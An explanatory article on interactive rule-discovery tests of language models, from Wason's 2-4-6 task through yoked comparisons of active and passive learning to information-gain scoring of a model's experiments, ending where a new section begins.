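# Interactive rule discovery as a test of language-model reasoning

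## What a rule-discovery test is and how it differs from a fixed question

In an interactive rule-discovery test, a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) has to find a hidden rule by experiment. It tries something, sees what happens, revises its idea of the rule and tries again. Most tests of language models ask fixed questions and supply the information needed to answer them, whereas in this kind the model must decide for itself what evidence to collect.

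The format goes back to the psychologist Peter Wason's *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960). Wason showed 29 psychology undergraduates the numbers 2, 4, 6 and told them that the triple fit a simple rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, they wrote down triples of their own, with a reason for each, and after each one he told them whether it fit. When they felt highly confident, they announced a rule. The record of one 19-year-old student follows.

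| Triple or announcement | Her reason | Experimenter's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12 | two added each time | fits |
| 14, 16, 18 | even numbers in order of size | fits |
| 20, 22, 24 | same reason | fits |
| 1, 3, 5 | two added each time | fits |
| *Rule: start anywhere and keep adding two* | | wrong |
| 2, 6, 10 | the middle number is the mean of the others | fits |
| 1, 50, 99 | same reason | fits |
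| *Rule: the middle number is the mean of the others* | | wrong |
| 3, 10, 17 | seven added each time | fits |
| 0, 3, 6 | three added each time | fits |
| *Rule: neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount* | | wrong |
| 12, 8, 4 | the same number subtracted each time | does not fit |
| *Rule: keep adding the same number* | | wrong |
| 1, 4, 9 | any three numbers in order of size | fits |
| *Rule: any three numbers in order of size* | | right |

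The true rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Her first guess was too narrow, but her first four trials could not have shown this, because any triple that rises in steps of two is also in increasing order. She would have heard "fits" for every such triple, however many she tried. Only the result for 1, 4, 9 in the table contradicts all four of her wrong rules.

Wason designed the task to create this trap. The obvious hypotheses are all narrower than the true rule, so a student can keep finding triples that confirm them. Six of the 29 students announced the correct rule at their first attempt, 22 announced a wrong one first, and one never announced a rule. The six had tried eight triples on average before their first announcement, and the 22 had tried fewer than four. Wason also divided the number of triples that went against the reasons a student had already written down by the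 number that agreed with them. This ratio averaged 1.79 for the six and 0.24 for the rest. After he told students that a rule was wrong, their next triple still fit that rule in more than half of the cases. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 21 of the students eventually found the correct rule.

Wason interpreted the results as a failure to try to refute one's own ideas. Later psychologists qualified that interpretation and distinguished positive tests from negative tests. A positive test is a case that should fit the rule if the current hypothesis is correct, and a negative test is one that should not. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), a version of the task for language models, uses the same distinction.

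Jhaveri and colleagues gave the task to eleven language models. They used a wider range of rules, and each starting triple fit at least four plausible rules. The model guessed the rule, proposed a triple, was told whether it fit, and guessed again, for 45 rounds. With instructions taken from Wason's, success rates ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B, a small model answering without written-out reasoning, to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, so these figures do not measure whether a model could identify its correct guess.

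### Fixed evidence and chosen evidence

One explanation Wason considered for his students' haste was that they were familiar with number-series puzzles, which are supposed to have a single correct continuation. "What comes after 2, 4, 6?" is a static question, because nothing the solver does can change the evidence given. The designer fixes some evidence *e*, a question *q* and a correct answer *a\**. The model reads *e* and *q* and returns an answer *a*, which scores 1 if *a* = *a\** and 0 otherwise. Collections such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions across school and university subjects) and GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic problems) have this form. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *From Passive to Active Reasoning*, call the skill they measure passive reasoning, because the problem contains enough information to derive the solution.

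In the interactive form the designer fixes a hidden function *f* from a set of inputs *X* to a set of outputs *Y*. In Wason's task *X* is the set of all triples and *Y* has two members, "fits" and "does not fit". Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*, write the procedure in this way. At turn *t* the model *M* picks an input on the basis of everything so far, and the function returns an output:

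xₜ = M(Hₜ₋₁),  yₜ = f(xₜ),  where Hₜ₋₁ = (x₁, y₁, …, xₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₁)

After *T* turns, exploration stops. The examiner then presents inputs the model has not tried and counts how many outputs the model predicts correctly.

A static question set gives every model the same evidence, but in a rule-discovery test, two models that face the same *f* build up different histories *H*. A poor choice at turn 3 leaves a model with less useful evidence at turn 4. The final score therefore reflects both the quality of the evidence a model gathered and how well the model used it.

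In this field, the agent is the model taking actions, and the environment is the program that holds the hidden rule and responds to each action. The response is called feedback, and one action and its response make a turn. The budget limits how much the agent may do. *Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) assigns each action a cost *c(aₜ)* and limits the total cost to *B*. If every action costs one unit, the budget is the maximum number of turns.

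No number of queries is large enough to identify the rule by logic alone. As *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) explains, infinitely many functions agree on any finite set of inputs and disagree elsewhere. Wason's student, for example, had not excluded "increasing numbers, none above a million". The problem needs added structure to be solvable. A preference for simple rules provides some of that structure, and a designer can also specify which population of inputs the recovered function has to get right.

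"Static" refers to the evidence within a question, so a test can have a fixed list of tasks and still be interactive. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, used a language model to classify 14,767 papers that introduced or updated tests of language models. The share describing tests in which feedback depended on the model's actions rose from 9.5% in the first eight months of 2024 to 28.2% in the same months of 2026. The share with fixed collections of tasks or starting positions stayed at about 95%, so most of the interactive tests in 2026 also had fixed collections. Wang did not check the accuracy of the labels by hand, though a 5% error rate would be too small to explain the rise. The interactive category is also much broader than rule discovery and includes, for example, tests of coding agents that revise a web page after feedback.

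### Environments with a state

The output of a function like Wason's doesn't depend on earlier tries. The triple 1, 4, 9 fits the rule whether the student tries it first or last. Many rule-discovery tests instead use an environment with a state, which is a full description of the current situation, such as where every object is and which doors are locked. An action changes the state according to hidden rules. The agent then receives an observation, which may show only part of the state. If a locked door and an unlocked one look the same on the screen, two different states produce the same observation, and the agent can tell them apart only by remembering what it did or by trying the handle. Such a system is called a partially observable Markov decision process. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) describes its text games in these terms.

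State makes experiments harder to interpret and sometimes impossible to repeat. The same action can have different results at different moments, so the agent has to work out whether the rule or the situation differs from what it supposed. It may also use up something it needs. In the Reactor puzzle from *IDEA* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the agent has a machine that combines two strings of letters by an unknown rule. Under one of the rules, the shorter string goes into the middle of the longer one, so AB and C yield ACB, while AB and CDE yield CDABE. The agent has to make a particular target string and can use each product as an ingredient in later reactions, so its early experiments determine what it has to work with later.

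### What the interactive form demands, and what it costs

The most obvious demand that a rule-discovery test adds to a fixed question is that the solver must choose the evidence. Other demands follow from this, such as keeping and comparing results that arrive one at a time. Wason gave his students a record sheet because he thought having to remember the results would only distort the reasoning he wanted to study. For a language model, the harness (the software that passes it observations and stores the history) keeps this record, though some harnesses do so better than others.

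The solver then has to change its hypothesis when the results contradict it. *From Reasoning to Learning* (He and Chen, 2025), a survey of work on hypothesis discovery, describes the cycle in the philosopher Charles Peirce's terms: abduction proposes an explanation, deduction derives its predictions, and induction compares them with what happened. A fixed question usually tests one of these at a time. The puzzles of He and colleagues required all three together, and 2024 models such as GPT-4o had trouble with each. They explored inefficiently, had difficulty planning a test of their current idea, and tended not to give up their first hypothesis when observations contradicted it.

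The agent also has to decide when it knows enough to answer, which a fixed question doesn't require because no more evidence is available. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this decision with problems that lacked a known number of facts. They recorded separately whether a model had gathered enough facts to determine the answer and whether its answer was right. Models often stopped too early. In logic problems that lacked two facts, they underestimated how much was missing about four times as often as they overestimated it. They answered these problems correctly when given all the missing facts, so the failure was in gathering the facts.

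Finally, many tests require the agent to act on the rule. With the Reactor, for example, the agent must both learn how strings combine and plan how to reach the target.

These demands lower scores, even on material that a model can handle when someone else has gathered it. *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2026) compares medical diagnosis with and without the full case information, and reports that success fell by about 20% on average when models had to question the patient themselves. The ranking of the models also changed. GPT-5-mini beat DeepSeek-v3.2 and GLM-4.6 with the full information but did worse than both without it. *InteractiveWorld* (2026), a test of visual assistants, had eight models attempt 120 tasks both live and as fixed sequences of images from the same scenes. The models scored higher on the fixed version, but they solved many tasks only in the live version, so the fixed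 version was not simply easier.

The extra demands of a rule-discovery test also create more ways to fail. A model may understand the problem and still fail because it formats a query badly or exceeds the query limit. *InteractBench* (2026), a set of 322 programming problems whose key information is available only through queries, separates these errors from faulty algorithms. Faulty algorithms caused most of the failures across 16 model configurations, but even the strongest reasoning models often broke the query format or exceeded the query limit. When a second language model answers the queries, a vague or mistaken reply may also mislead a competent agent.

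Interactive tests are also expensive to run. Yue and colleagues compared how many tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, were used in interactive runs and in single attempts at the same 52 hard mathematics problems. The difference varied greatly by model. Grok-4.1-fast used about a third more tokens when it could check intermediate steps with a judge, and Qwen3-max used eight times as many. Long games cost even more, and Battleday and colleagues capped most of their runs at $200 per game and mostly let each model play each game once.

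When each item takes a lot of resources, a test has few items and its scores are noisy. Yue and colleagues, for example, used 46 situation puzzles. Each is a short, paradoxical story with a hidden explanation, and the model has 20 rounds in which to ask yes-or-no questions or submit an answer. No model solved any puzzle from the story alone, so the interaction was necessary. With it, Gemini 3 Flash solved 14 puzzles (30.4%) and GPT-5-mini solved 8 (17.4%). The usual 95% margin of error on 14 out of 46 is about 13 percentage points either way, as wide as the gap between the two models. A ranking from a test this small is therefore much less reliable than scores given to one decimal place imply. With a thousand independent puzzles, the margin would be about 3 points.

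### Four families of test

Rule-discovery tests and their near relatives fall into four families, which differ mainly in what lies hidden and how the agent gets at it.

In query games, the agent asks questions to identify a hidden object, number or story. Twenty Questions is the best-known example. Zhou and colleagues use a number game in which the agent has to find a four-digit code with no repeated digit. After each guess, it learns how many digits are correct and in place, and how many are correct but misplaced. At the start 5,040 codes are possible, and each reply rules out the codes that would have produced a different reply. The remaining codes are the hypothesis space, which a computer can list exactly in this game, so it is easy to check whether a guess was informative. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, found the code in 35% of games with 25 rounds. Because the agent is looking for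 a fact under known rules, query games test how well it gathers evidence more than how well it invents hypotheses.

Black-box function tests come directly from Wason's task. The agent supplies inputs, reads outputs and tries to work out the function. Yin and colleagues built 96 black boxes of six kinds. In one kind, the black box is a cipher. The agent submits any text, receives the encrypted version, and after 10 or 20 turns must encrypt new text itself. The best of the 19 models they tested, OpenAI's o3 from 2025, averaged over 70% on most of the easy black boxes and roughly 40% on most of the hard ones. In the card game Eleusis, players infer a dealer's secret rule from the cards the dealer accepts. The game has the same structure as a black-box test, except that the rule may depend on earlier cards.

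In a game without instructions, the agent isn't told the rules or the goal. It sees a screen and a few permitted actions, and has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents such games as coloured grids, and DiG-bench presents them as short strings of text.

Simulated-science tests present the hidden rule as a law of nature and the actions as experiments. In NewtonBench, as Battleday and colleagues describe it, the designers alter well-known physical laws so that a model cannot succeed by reciting the textbook version. Other tests of this kind draw on biology, psychology or ecology. Simulated-science tests resemble real research more closely than a number game does, but their results depend on both the model's ability to discover rules and what it already knows about the subject.

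### Hidden rules with fixed examples

A test can have a hidden rule without being interactive. In ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and its successor ARC-AGI-2 (2025), the test taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each pair showing a grid before and after a transformation, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule is sometimes difficult to find, but the designer has chosen every example. The ARC Prize Foundation describes both tests as inference from static input and output pairs.

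*InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) takes the same approach with strings of letters. A typical rule might turn every *a* that follows a *b* into a *b*. The model receives a list of strings before and after the change and has to state the rule. The number of possible rules grows very quickly, and by the paper's formula it reaches 2⁶⁴ for an alphabet of four letters and rules that look at three letters at a time. Mathematicians have proved that, for these simple classes of rule, an efficient algorithm can recover the rule exactly from a certain small set of examples, and the list can include that set. OpenAI's o3-mini still often failed in early 2025, and missing evidence cannot explain those failures.

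An interactive test offers no such guarantee, because whether the evidence is sufficient depends on what the agent chose to try. Fixed examples therefore isolate inference better, but they don't measure how well the agent chooses its next experiment. The same hidden function can be used in both kinds of test. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) used three kinds of black box: small list-processing programs, artificial languages and an equation from economics. In one condition, the model received up to 100 input and output pairs drawn at random. In the other, it started with ten such pairs and then had up to 50 rounds. In each round it could submit a new query, check a prediction of its own, or stop and state its hypothesis.

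## Whether choosing its own evidence helps a model

In the experiment by Geng and colleagues, GPT-4o recovered the hidden rules better when it chose its own queries than when it was given randomly drawn examples. The chosen queries may be better evidence, in which case anyone who reads the results should benefit. Or the choosing itself may help, for instance because each query resolves an uncertainty the model had at that moment.

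If choosing its own experiments helps a model only by producing better data, a test designer could record one good set of experiments and give it to every model as a static question set. If the act of choosing also helps, models would do worse on the recorded set than their live test results would suggest.

### The yoked comparison

Psychologists separate the two explanations with a yoked comparison. One learner chooses experiments and sees the results. A second learner passively receives the same data, and both then answer the same questions. Let *A* be the score of the active learner, *Y* the score of the yoked one, and *R* the score of a learner who gets random data. Then

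A − R = (Y − R) + (A − Y)

*Y − R* measures how much the chosen data help a learner who did not choose them, and *A − Y* measures the additional gain attributed to choosing them. *A − Y* also includes the effects of any other differences between the active and yoked learners, so its accuracy as a measure of the effect of choosing depends on how well the experiment controls those differences.

*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) traces the design to research on animals. In the classic experiment, two dogs received the same electric shocks, but only one could end a shock by pressing a panel. In another experiment, one kitten moved itself through a room while its partner was carried along. The psychologist Russell Church objected that the paired animals are different individuals, and that the outcomes always fit the behaviour of the animal in control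 better than its partner's. Testing more pairs does not remove that bias.

Church's objection also applies to rule discovery. In Wason's task, learning that 1, 3, 5 fits the rule refutes the hypothesis "even numbers in increasing order". A yoked partner who suspects "numbers that rise in equal steps" learns nothing from the same trial, because that hypothesis also predicts that the triple fits. Language models can be matched more closely than animals, since the yoked learner can be an exact copy of the active one, but the copies may still form different hypotheses.

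Machine-learning researchers have also yoked one artificial learner to another. Schulz describes work by Ostrovski and colleagues in which a passive agent failed to learn a task despite training on exactly the data from which an active agent had learned it. Schulz yoked two copies of a small language model so that both received the same rewards, which depended on only one copy's answers. That copy later learned a new task faster. These results concern training, which changes a model's weights. In a rule-discovery test, the weights normally stay fixed and the model learns only from the text in its context, so the yoked comparison needs repeating there.

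### GPT-4o and three kinds of black box

Geng and colleagues did this with their three kinds of black box. One of the 100 list programs returns the third number of a list, and one of the 46 artificial languages consists of some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. The economic equation gives the value of a basket of goods to a buyer:

U = (Σ aᵢxᵢʳ)^(1/r)

The quantity of each good is *xᵢ*, the weights *aᵢ* add up to 1, and *r* sets how easily one good can replace another. The model saw pairs of baskets, was told which one the buyer preferred, and had to recover the weights and *r*. For programs and languages, another version of GPT-4o graded the rule the model stated. For the equation, the score was based on numerical error.

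In the passive condition, where GPT-4o had only random observations, the standard of comparison was Bayesian inference, which gives every rule *H* in the hypothesis space a starting probability, usually higher for simpler rules, and updates it on the data *D*:

P(H | D) ∝ P(D | H) · P(H)

The Bayesian programs give more probability to rules that make the observed data more likely. With few observations, GPT-4o did better than these programs on lists and languages, perhaps because it already had information about what such rules tend to look like. Its scores peaked at about 10 observations, while the Bayesian programs kept improving, so the extra observations contained usable information that GPT-4o did not extract. The comparison is demanding, however, because each Bayesian program searched a hypothesis space built for its own kind of black box and assumed to contain the true rule, and GPT-4o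 had no such help.

In the active condition, GPT-4o's scores rose with the number of query rounds on all three kinds of black box. They exceeded its passive scores but stayed below the Bayesian ones. In one run, the language consisted of As, the same number of Bs, and twice as many Cs. GPT-4o first guessed that the numbers of As and Bs could vary independently. The black box rejected its queries AABBBCCCC and ABCCCC but accepted AABBCCCC. GPT-4o then stated the correct rule and checked it on ABCC.

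Part of this gain on languages may come from the fact that a query can reveal that a string is invalid. The random observations were all valid strings, and no number of valid strings can refute a rule that is too broad.

A yoked comparison controls for that, because the passive learner also sees the rejected strings. Geng and colleagues gave the data GPT-4o had collected to a second run of GPT-4o as plain observations. The second run scored lower than the active run on all three kinds of black box. They also gave the data to Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, which did about as well as with random observations, or slightly better, and consistently worse than when it made its own queries. In the equation above, *Y − R* was small for Llama, and *A − Y* made up most of the gain. The Bayesian programs did not generally benefit from GPT-4o's queries either, so the queries do not seem to have been especially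 good evidence in themselves.

This result is weaker support for the value of choosing than it appears, because *A − Y* also includes the benefit of having notes. While making queries, the active GPT-4o also wrote down its current hypothesis and an analysis of the results so far. The yoked GPT-4o received the queries and results without these notes.

Another comparison by Geng and colleagues gives some idea of how useful the notes are. GPT-4o made its own queries in every run, but in some runs it also analysed the data freely once every five queries.

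| Black box | Queries without analysis | Queries with free analysis |
|---|---|---|
| List programs | 43.4 | 50.8 |
| Artificial languages | 24.1 | 34.7 |
| Economic equation | 34.8 | 38.0 |

The analysis raised the score on every kind of black box, with the largest gain, 10.6 points, on languages. Some of this gain may have come from better queries, so the table does not isolate the direct effect of the analysis either. The form of the analysis also mattered, since GPT-4o's score on list programs fell to 19.2 when it had to write its hypothesis as a Python program instead.

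Like GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 improved on nearly all of the black boxes when they could make queries. DeepSeek-R1, the only one of these models that reasoned at length before answering, also showed signs of continuing to learn from passive observations. However, the same-model yoked comparison covers only GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

GPT-4o's gain also disappeared on a fourth black box, a board game with a hidden winning condition. For each query, the model had to set up a board and propose a move, and it could also predict the resulting board. Geng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o failed to probe the cases that mattered because these queries were hard to compose.

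### Overcomplication and overlooking

To find out why GPT-4o learned so little from random observations, two people examined 20 badly failed attempts for each kind of black box. They found two common failures. In overcomplication, the model reads too much into the data and states a rule more complicated than the true one. In overlooking, it neglects the data or settles for a conclusion too general to be informative.

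Overcomplication accounted for 17 of the 20 failures on list programs. For the program that returns the third number of a list, GPT-4o proposed sorting the list and then returning the third number. The first observation it had seen was the list 97, 53, 5, 33, 65, 62, 51 with the output 5, but sorting that list would have given 51. The two failures can therefore overlap, since the overcomplicated rule also contradicted evidence the model had already seen.

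On the economic equation, 16 of the 20 failures were cases of overlooking. In one, the true weights were 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, but GPT-4o gave 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. It wrote that it had analysed the preferences and tested various combinations, but it had not put any of the observed baskets into the formula. On the languages, 8 failures were cases of overcomplication, 11 were cases of overlooking and one was neither. When every valid string consisted of three copies of a shorter string, GPT-4o reported that the strings were made of "repeated patterns" but missed that there were always three copies.

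Geng and colleagues argue that making queries helps a model overcome both failures. A query can do this by testing a rule on a case where it might be wrong. Their evidence is indirect, because the annotators sorted failures only from the passive runs and did not count how many remained once the model could make queries. They did find that queries helped less as list programs grew more complex, but helped more on the harder cases of the economic equation.

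### Adults and the nexiom machine

*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a yoked comparison on people, using a simulated machine and four objects. Some of the objects, called nexioms, can switch the machine on. One nexiom on the machine is enough under an "any suffices" rule, while an "all needed" rule requires every nexiom to be there. Participants had to work out which objects were nexioms and which rule applied, so there were 32 possible hypotheses at the start.

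The "all needed" rule is harder to establish. If the machine switches on with objects 1 and 2 on it, either object may have done it alone, or both may have been necessary, and only further tests can distinguish these possibilities. In earlier studies, adults who watched a fixed demonstration tended to assume that any nexiom would suffice, even where preschool children inferred that all were needed. Samiei and colleagues wanted to know whether adults would do better if they could run the tests themselves.

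They recruited 306 adults and put 102 in each of three conditions. Active explorers tested combinations of their choice and stopped when they were satisfied. Each passive observer watched one active explorer's tests and outcomes. Each passive proposer also made up tests, but received the outcomes of an active explorer's tests instead of their own. In each condition, 51 people faced each of the two rules. The shares who answered correctly under the "all needed" rule were as follows:

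| Condition | Identified exactly the right objects | Chose the right rule of two |
|---|---|---|
| Active explorers | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Passive observers | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Passive proposers | 0.12 | 0.57 |

Under the "any suffices" rule all three groups generally did better, and the active explorers still did best.

The observers had the same data as the explorers and, unlike GPT-4o in the yoked condition, did not have their own notes removed. Their lower score on objects is therefore better evidence that choosing helps the chooser. With 51 people in each group, the 24-percentage-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about ±19 points, if the groups are treated as independent. The 13-point gap on the rule has a margin of about ±17 points, so chance could explain it. The observers also had to stop when their partners did, so anyone who still had doubts could not run another test. This would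 lower the observers' scores even if choosing had no other benefit.

The proposers' score of 0.12 corresponds to about six people out of 51, and a random choice of objects would succeed one time in 16. Samiei and colleagues conclude that planning a test does not help unless one also sees its outcome. The condition is hard to interpret, though, because a proposer who took the outcome they saw as the answer to their own test would have learned something false. The low score may therefore reflect misleading evidence more than the loss of control.

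Samiei and colleagues then gave the active version of the task to six language models, 24 times for each rule. In the next table, a run is correct only if the participant or model identified both the objects and the rule. The adults in the table are the active explorers.

| | "All needed" | "Any suffices" |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
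| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek-chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

GPT-5, released in 2025, did better than the average adult on both rules, but *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* describes the models as lagging behind the best human explorers on the "all needed" rule. Those explorers were a small group selected for perfect accuracy, so a model could at most have matched them. The counts for the models are also less precise than 24 runs would suggest, because the runs repeated six arrangements of the objects four times each, at a setting that makes a model's answers vary little.

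The paper also states that language models "do not consistently gain from choosing their own interventions", but its data cannot establish this. The models did only the active version, so there is no passive score for comparison. They were weaker on the "all needed" rule, as people are, but that doesn't show whether they would have done better or worse with someone else's tests.

### What newer models gain from choosing

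No one seems to have directly replicated the yoked comparison on a current model yet. Several experiments from 2026 come close, and together they suggest that choosing its own evidence matters less to a model's performance than GPT-4o's results suggested.

*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio et al., 2026) compared active and passive learning directly. The hidden rule was a computer program that plays a game such as poker, and the model had to write a program that makes the same moves. In the passive condition, the model watched the hidden program play against 20 sampled opponents in each of five rounds. In the active condition, it could also write up to five opponents per round to force the hidden program into situations that would reveal how it plays. The table gives the average difference between the two programs' moves, from 0 for identical moves to 1.

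| Model | Passive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Only DeepSeek v4 Pro improved by more than about 0.01. GPT-5.4-mini showed no change on average, but it did worse in one game, BattleSnake, where the difference grew from 0.21 to 0.32. The comparison should, if anything, favour the active condition, which added the model's own experiments to the games it watched anyway. But watching a program play is already informative, and each experiment required working code. Rahmani and colleagues found that weaker models often wrote opponents that did nothing, while GPT-5 designed opponents to survive long enough to show more of the hidden program's behaviour.

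Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026) found in *AdaExploreBench* that extra evidence helped recent models much more when they did not have to look for it. The models had to choose among four actions in a series of cases, set in fields such as healthcare or finance, under a hidden rule that changed partway through without notice. Normally the harness removed each finished case from view, so a model had to learn the rule mainly from cases it had made up and tested. When the finished cases stayed in view, accuracy rose by an average of 9.4 percentage points, on a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice 100. When the harness instead forced the models to run more tests of their own, the average number of distinct tests rose from 33.9 to 53.8 and accuracy fell by 2 points.

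The models in this test included GPT-6 Sol, which scored 61.9% under the normal conditions. Wang and colleagues conclude that models reason well from good evidence but have trouble obtaining it. Two features of the design qualify that conclusion. The finished cases were extra data, whereas a yoked learner would have received the same data as an active one. They also came from the same population as the cases used for scoring, which made them unusually relevant. Qwen3.8-27B did worse when given the finished cases, apparently because it ran fewer tests of its own and kept trusting cases from before the rule changed.

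Experiments that a model chooses itself do not always provide better evidence than random ones. In the game *ZendoWorld*, agents build scenes and learn whether each one fits a hidden rule. *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) reports that randomly generated scenes were a surprisingly strong baseline against scenes chosen to test a hypothesis.

### Learning from another agent's record

If choosing its own experiments helps an agent because it understands them best, another agent should do worse with the same record. *WILT* (Banatt, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reported an early test of this, with mixed results. Models tried to find 50 rules in a version of Wason's task, with up to 30 trials for each. Other models then guessed the rules from those trials alone, without the first model's written reasoning. OpenAI's o1-mini found 13 rules from its own trials and 19 from those of ChatGPT-4o, which had itself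 found only 11. The most rules any model found from its own trials was 14, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

On this task, a strong reasoner could do better with someone else's evidence than with its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern and lost more than other models when it had to work from its own trials without its reasoning. The gap between 13 and 19 rules out of 50 could be due to chance, and it comes from one pairing among many. But it is consistent with o1-mini running fewer trials per rule, about 12 compared with about 16 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Banatt and colleagues attribute o1-mini's lower score in the interactive test to gathering too little evidence.

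*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) provides the most relevant result for frontier models. Liu built 56 small text worlds with hidden rules. In one, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and the agent has to discover that two of the lamps display the settings the dials need. An agent plays each world for eight "lives", each starting from a different situation, so it cannot repeat a sequence of moves that worked before. The score for a life is the number of marks reached, from 0 to 5.

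In one condition, a single agent played all eight lives and kept its whole history, including its reasoning. In another, a fresh agent played each life after reading the complete record of screens and actions from the earlier lives, without the reasoning. Liu compared the two on ten worlds for each of three models, averaging scores over the last four lives. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 4.24 with its own history and 4.29 with the record. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.30 marks higher with its own history, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.49 marks lower with its own history than with the record. Scores fell sharply only when agents had to pass on short notes instead of the full record.

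Each fresh agent still chose its own actions during its one life and read a record from earlier agents in its own chain, so the data in the two conditions were not identical and these agents were not strictly yoked learners. But Liu did remove the earlier agents' written reasoning, which GPT-4o also lost in the yoked condition, and scores did not fall. The most likely explanation is that a recent model can redo the analysis from the raw results. Liu ran the models at a high reasoning setting, whereas GPT-4o does not reason at length unless prompted to. If that explanation is right, much of GPT-4o's drop in score came from losing its written reasoning, though only a comparison on identical data could confirm this.

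### Replacing experiments with a recording

In the yoked comparisons, both GPT-4o and adults did better with data they had chosen than passive recipients did with the same data. The comparisons differ in what the recipients lacked, and newer models seem able to make up for most of it. The evidence that choosing data improves a learner's understanding is therefore stronger for people than for current models. For models, the stronger reason to keep a test interactive is that it measures whether they can obtain good evidence.

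*ReplaySCM* (2026), by contrast, is a static test. The model receives tables recording how a system of variables behaved when an experimenter intervened on it, and must write a program that reproduces the system's workings. Two conventional algorithms are given the same tables for comparison.

A static test, which gives models a fixed set of trials, can rank them differently from one in which they choose their own. In the experiment by Banatt and colleagues, o1-mini was by far the best at inferring rules from given trials, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet narrowly beat it when both had to collect their own. A static test would not have shown o1-mini's tendency to stop early.

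The choice of recording also affects the score. A careless experimenter's results may fit several rules, so that even a perfect reasoner has to guess, while a thorough experimenter's may make the rule obvious. With the nexiom machine, a designer could record all 15 combinations of the four objects, but the model would then not need to decide which tests matter. With Wason's triples, no complete record is possible, and a model that thinks of a rule the experimenter never considered may find no trial that tests it. Using recordings from several experimenters would at least show how much a model's score depends on whose experiments it reads.

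To measure what a particular model gains from choosing its own evidence, a researcher would have to let one copy choose and then give the same results to two fresh copies, one with the first copy's analysis and one without it. Another copy would receive an equal number of random observations. All the copies would need the same opportunity to reason before answering, so that thinking time could not explain any difference between them.

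## How good the model's experiments are

A model's final answer depends on both its experiments and how well it interprets the results, so some researchers also score the experiments.

### Information gain

The simplest such score counts the hypotheses that a result rules out. If *N* hypotheses fit the evidence before an experiment and *N′* still fit it afterwards, then

information gain = log₂(N / N′) bits

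A result that halves the list gains 1 bit. A result that every remaining hypothesis predicted gains nothing.

Samiei and colleagues scored tests on their nexiom machine in this way. Any of the four objects may be a nexiom, so there are 16 possible sets of nexioms, including the empty set. Each set can go with the "any suffices" rule or the "all needed" rule, which makes 32 hypotheses. If there are no nexioms, an "any suffices" machine never switches on, and an "all needed" machine is always on because no required object is missing.

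Suppose a player puts only object 1 on the machine. Under "any suffices", the machine switches on if object 1 is a nexiom, as it is in 8 of the 16 sets. Under "all needed", it switches on only if no nexiom is missing, which is true of just two sets: the empty set and object 1 alone. So 10 hypotheses predict "on" and 22 predict "off". Seeing "on" would gain log₂(32/10) = 1.68 bits, and seeing "off" would gain log₂(32/22) = 0.54 bits. If all 32 hypotheses are equally likely, the expected gain is

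(10/32) × 1.68 + (22/32) × 0.54 = 0.90 bits

Testing two objects together is slightly better. Twelve "any suffices" hypotheses and four "all needed" ones predict "on", so the 32 hypotheses split 16 to 16 and either result provides exactly 1 bit of information. No test with two possible results can have a higher expected gain.

| Objects on the machine | Hypotheses predicting "on" | Hypotheses predicting "off" | Expected gain (bits) |
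|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 31 | 0.20 |
| one | 10 | 22 | 0.90 |
| two | 16 | 16 | 1.00 |
| three | 22 | 10 | 0.90 |
| four | 31 | 1 | 0.20 |

A player's actual information gain also depends on luck. Suppose the machine needs both object 1 and object 2. If a player tests them together, the machine switches on and 16 hypotheses remain. Testing object 1 alone then leaves six, and testing object 2 alone leaves only the true one. The last test gained 2.58 bits, but its expected gain was only 0.65 bits because five of the six remaining hypotheses predicted the opposite result. Testing objects 3 and 4 together would have split the six evenly. Expected gain is therefore better for judging how well the player chose tests, while actual gain is better for measuring how much the player learned.

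Narrowing 32 hypotheses to one always takes 5 bits of information, so players who finish can be compared on efficiency only by how many tests they used. A player who could halve the list with every test would need five. The adults who solved the "all needed" version used about 11 on average, and GPT-5 used about 10 in its successful runs.

### When nobody can list the hypotheses

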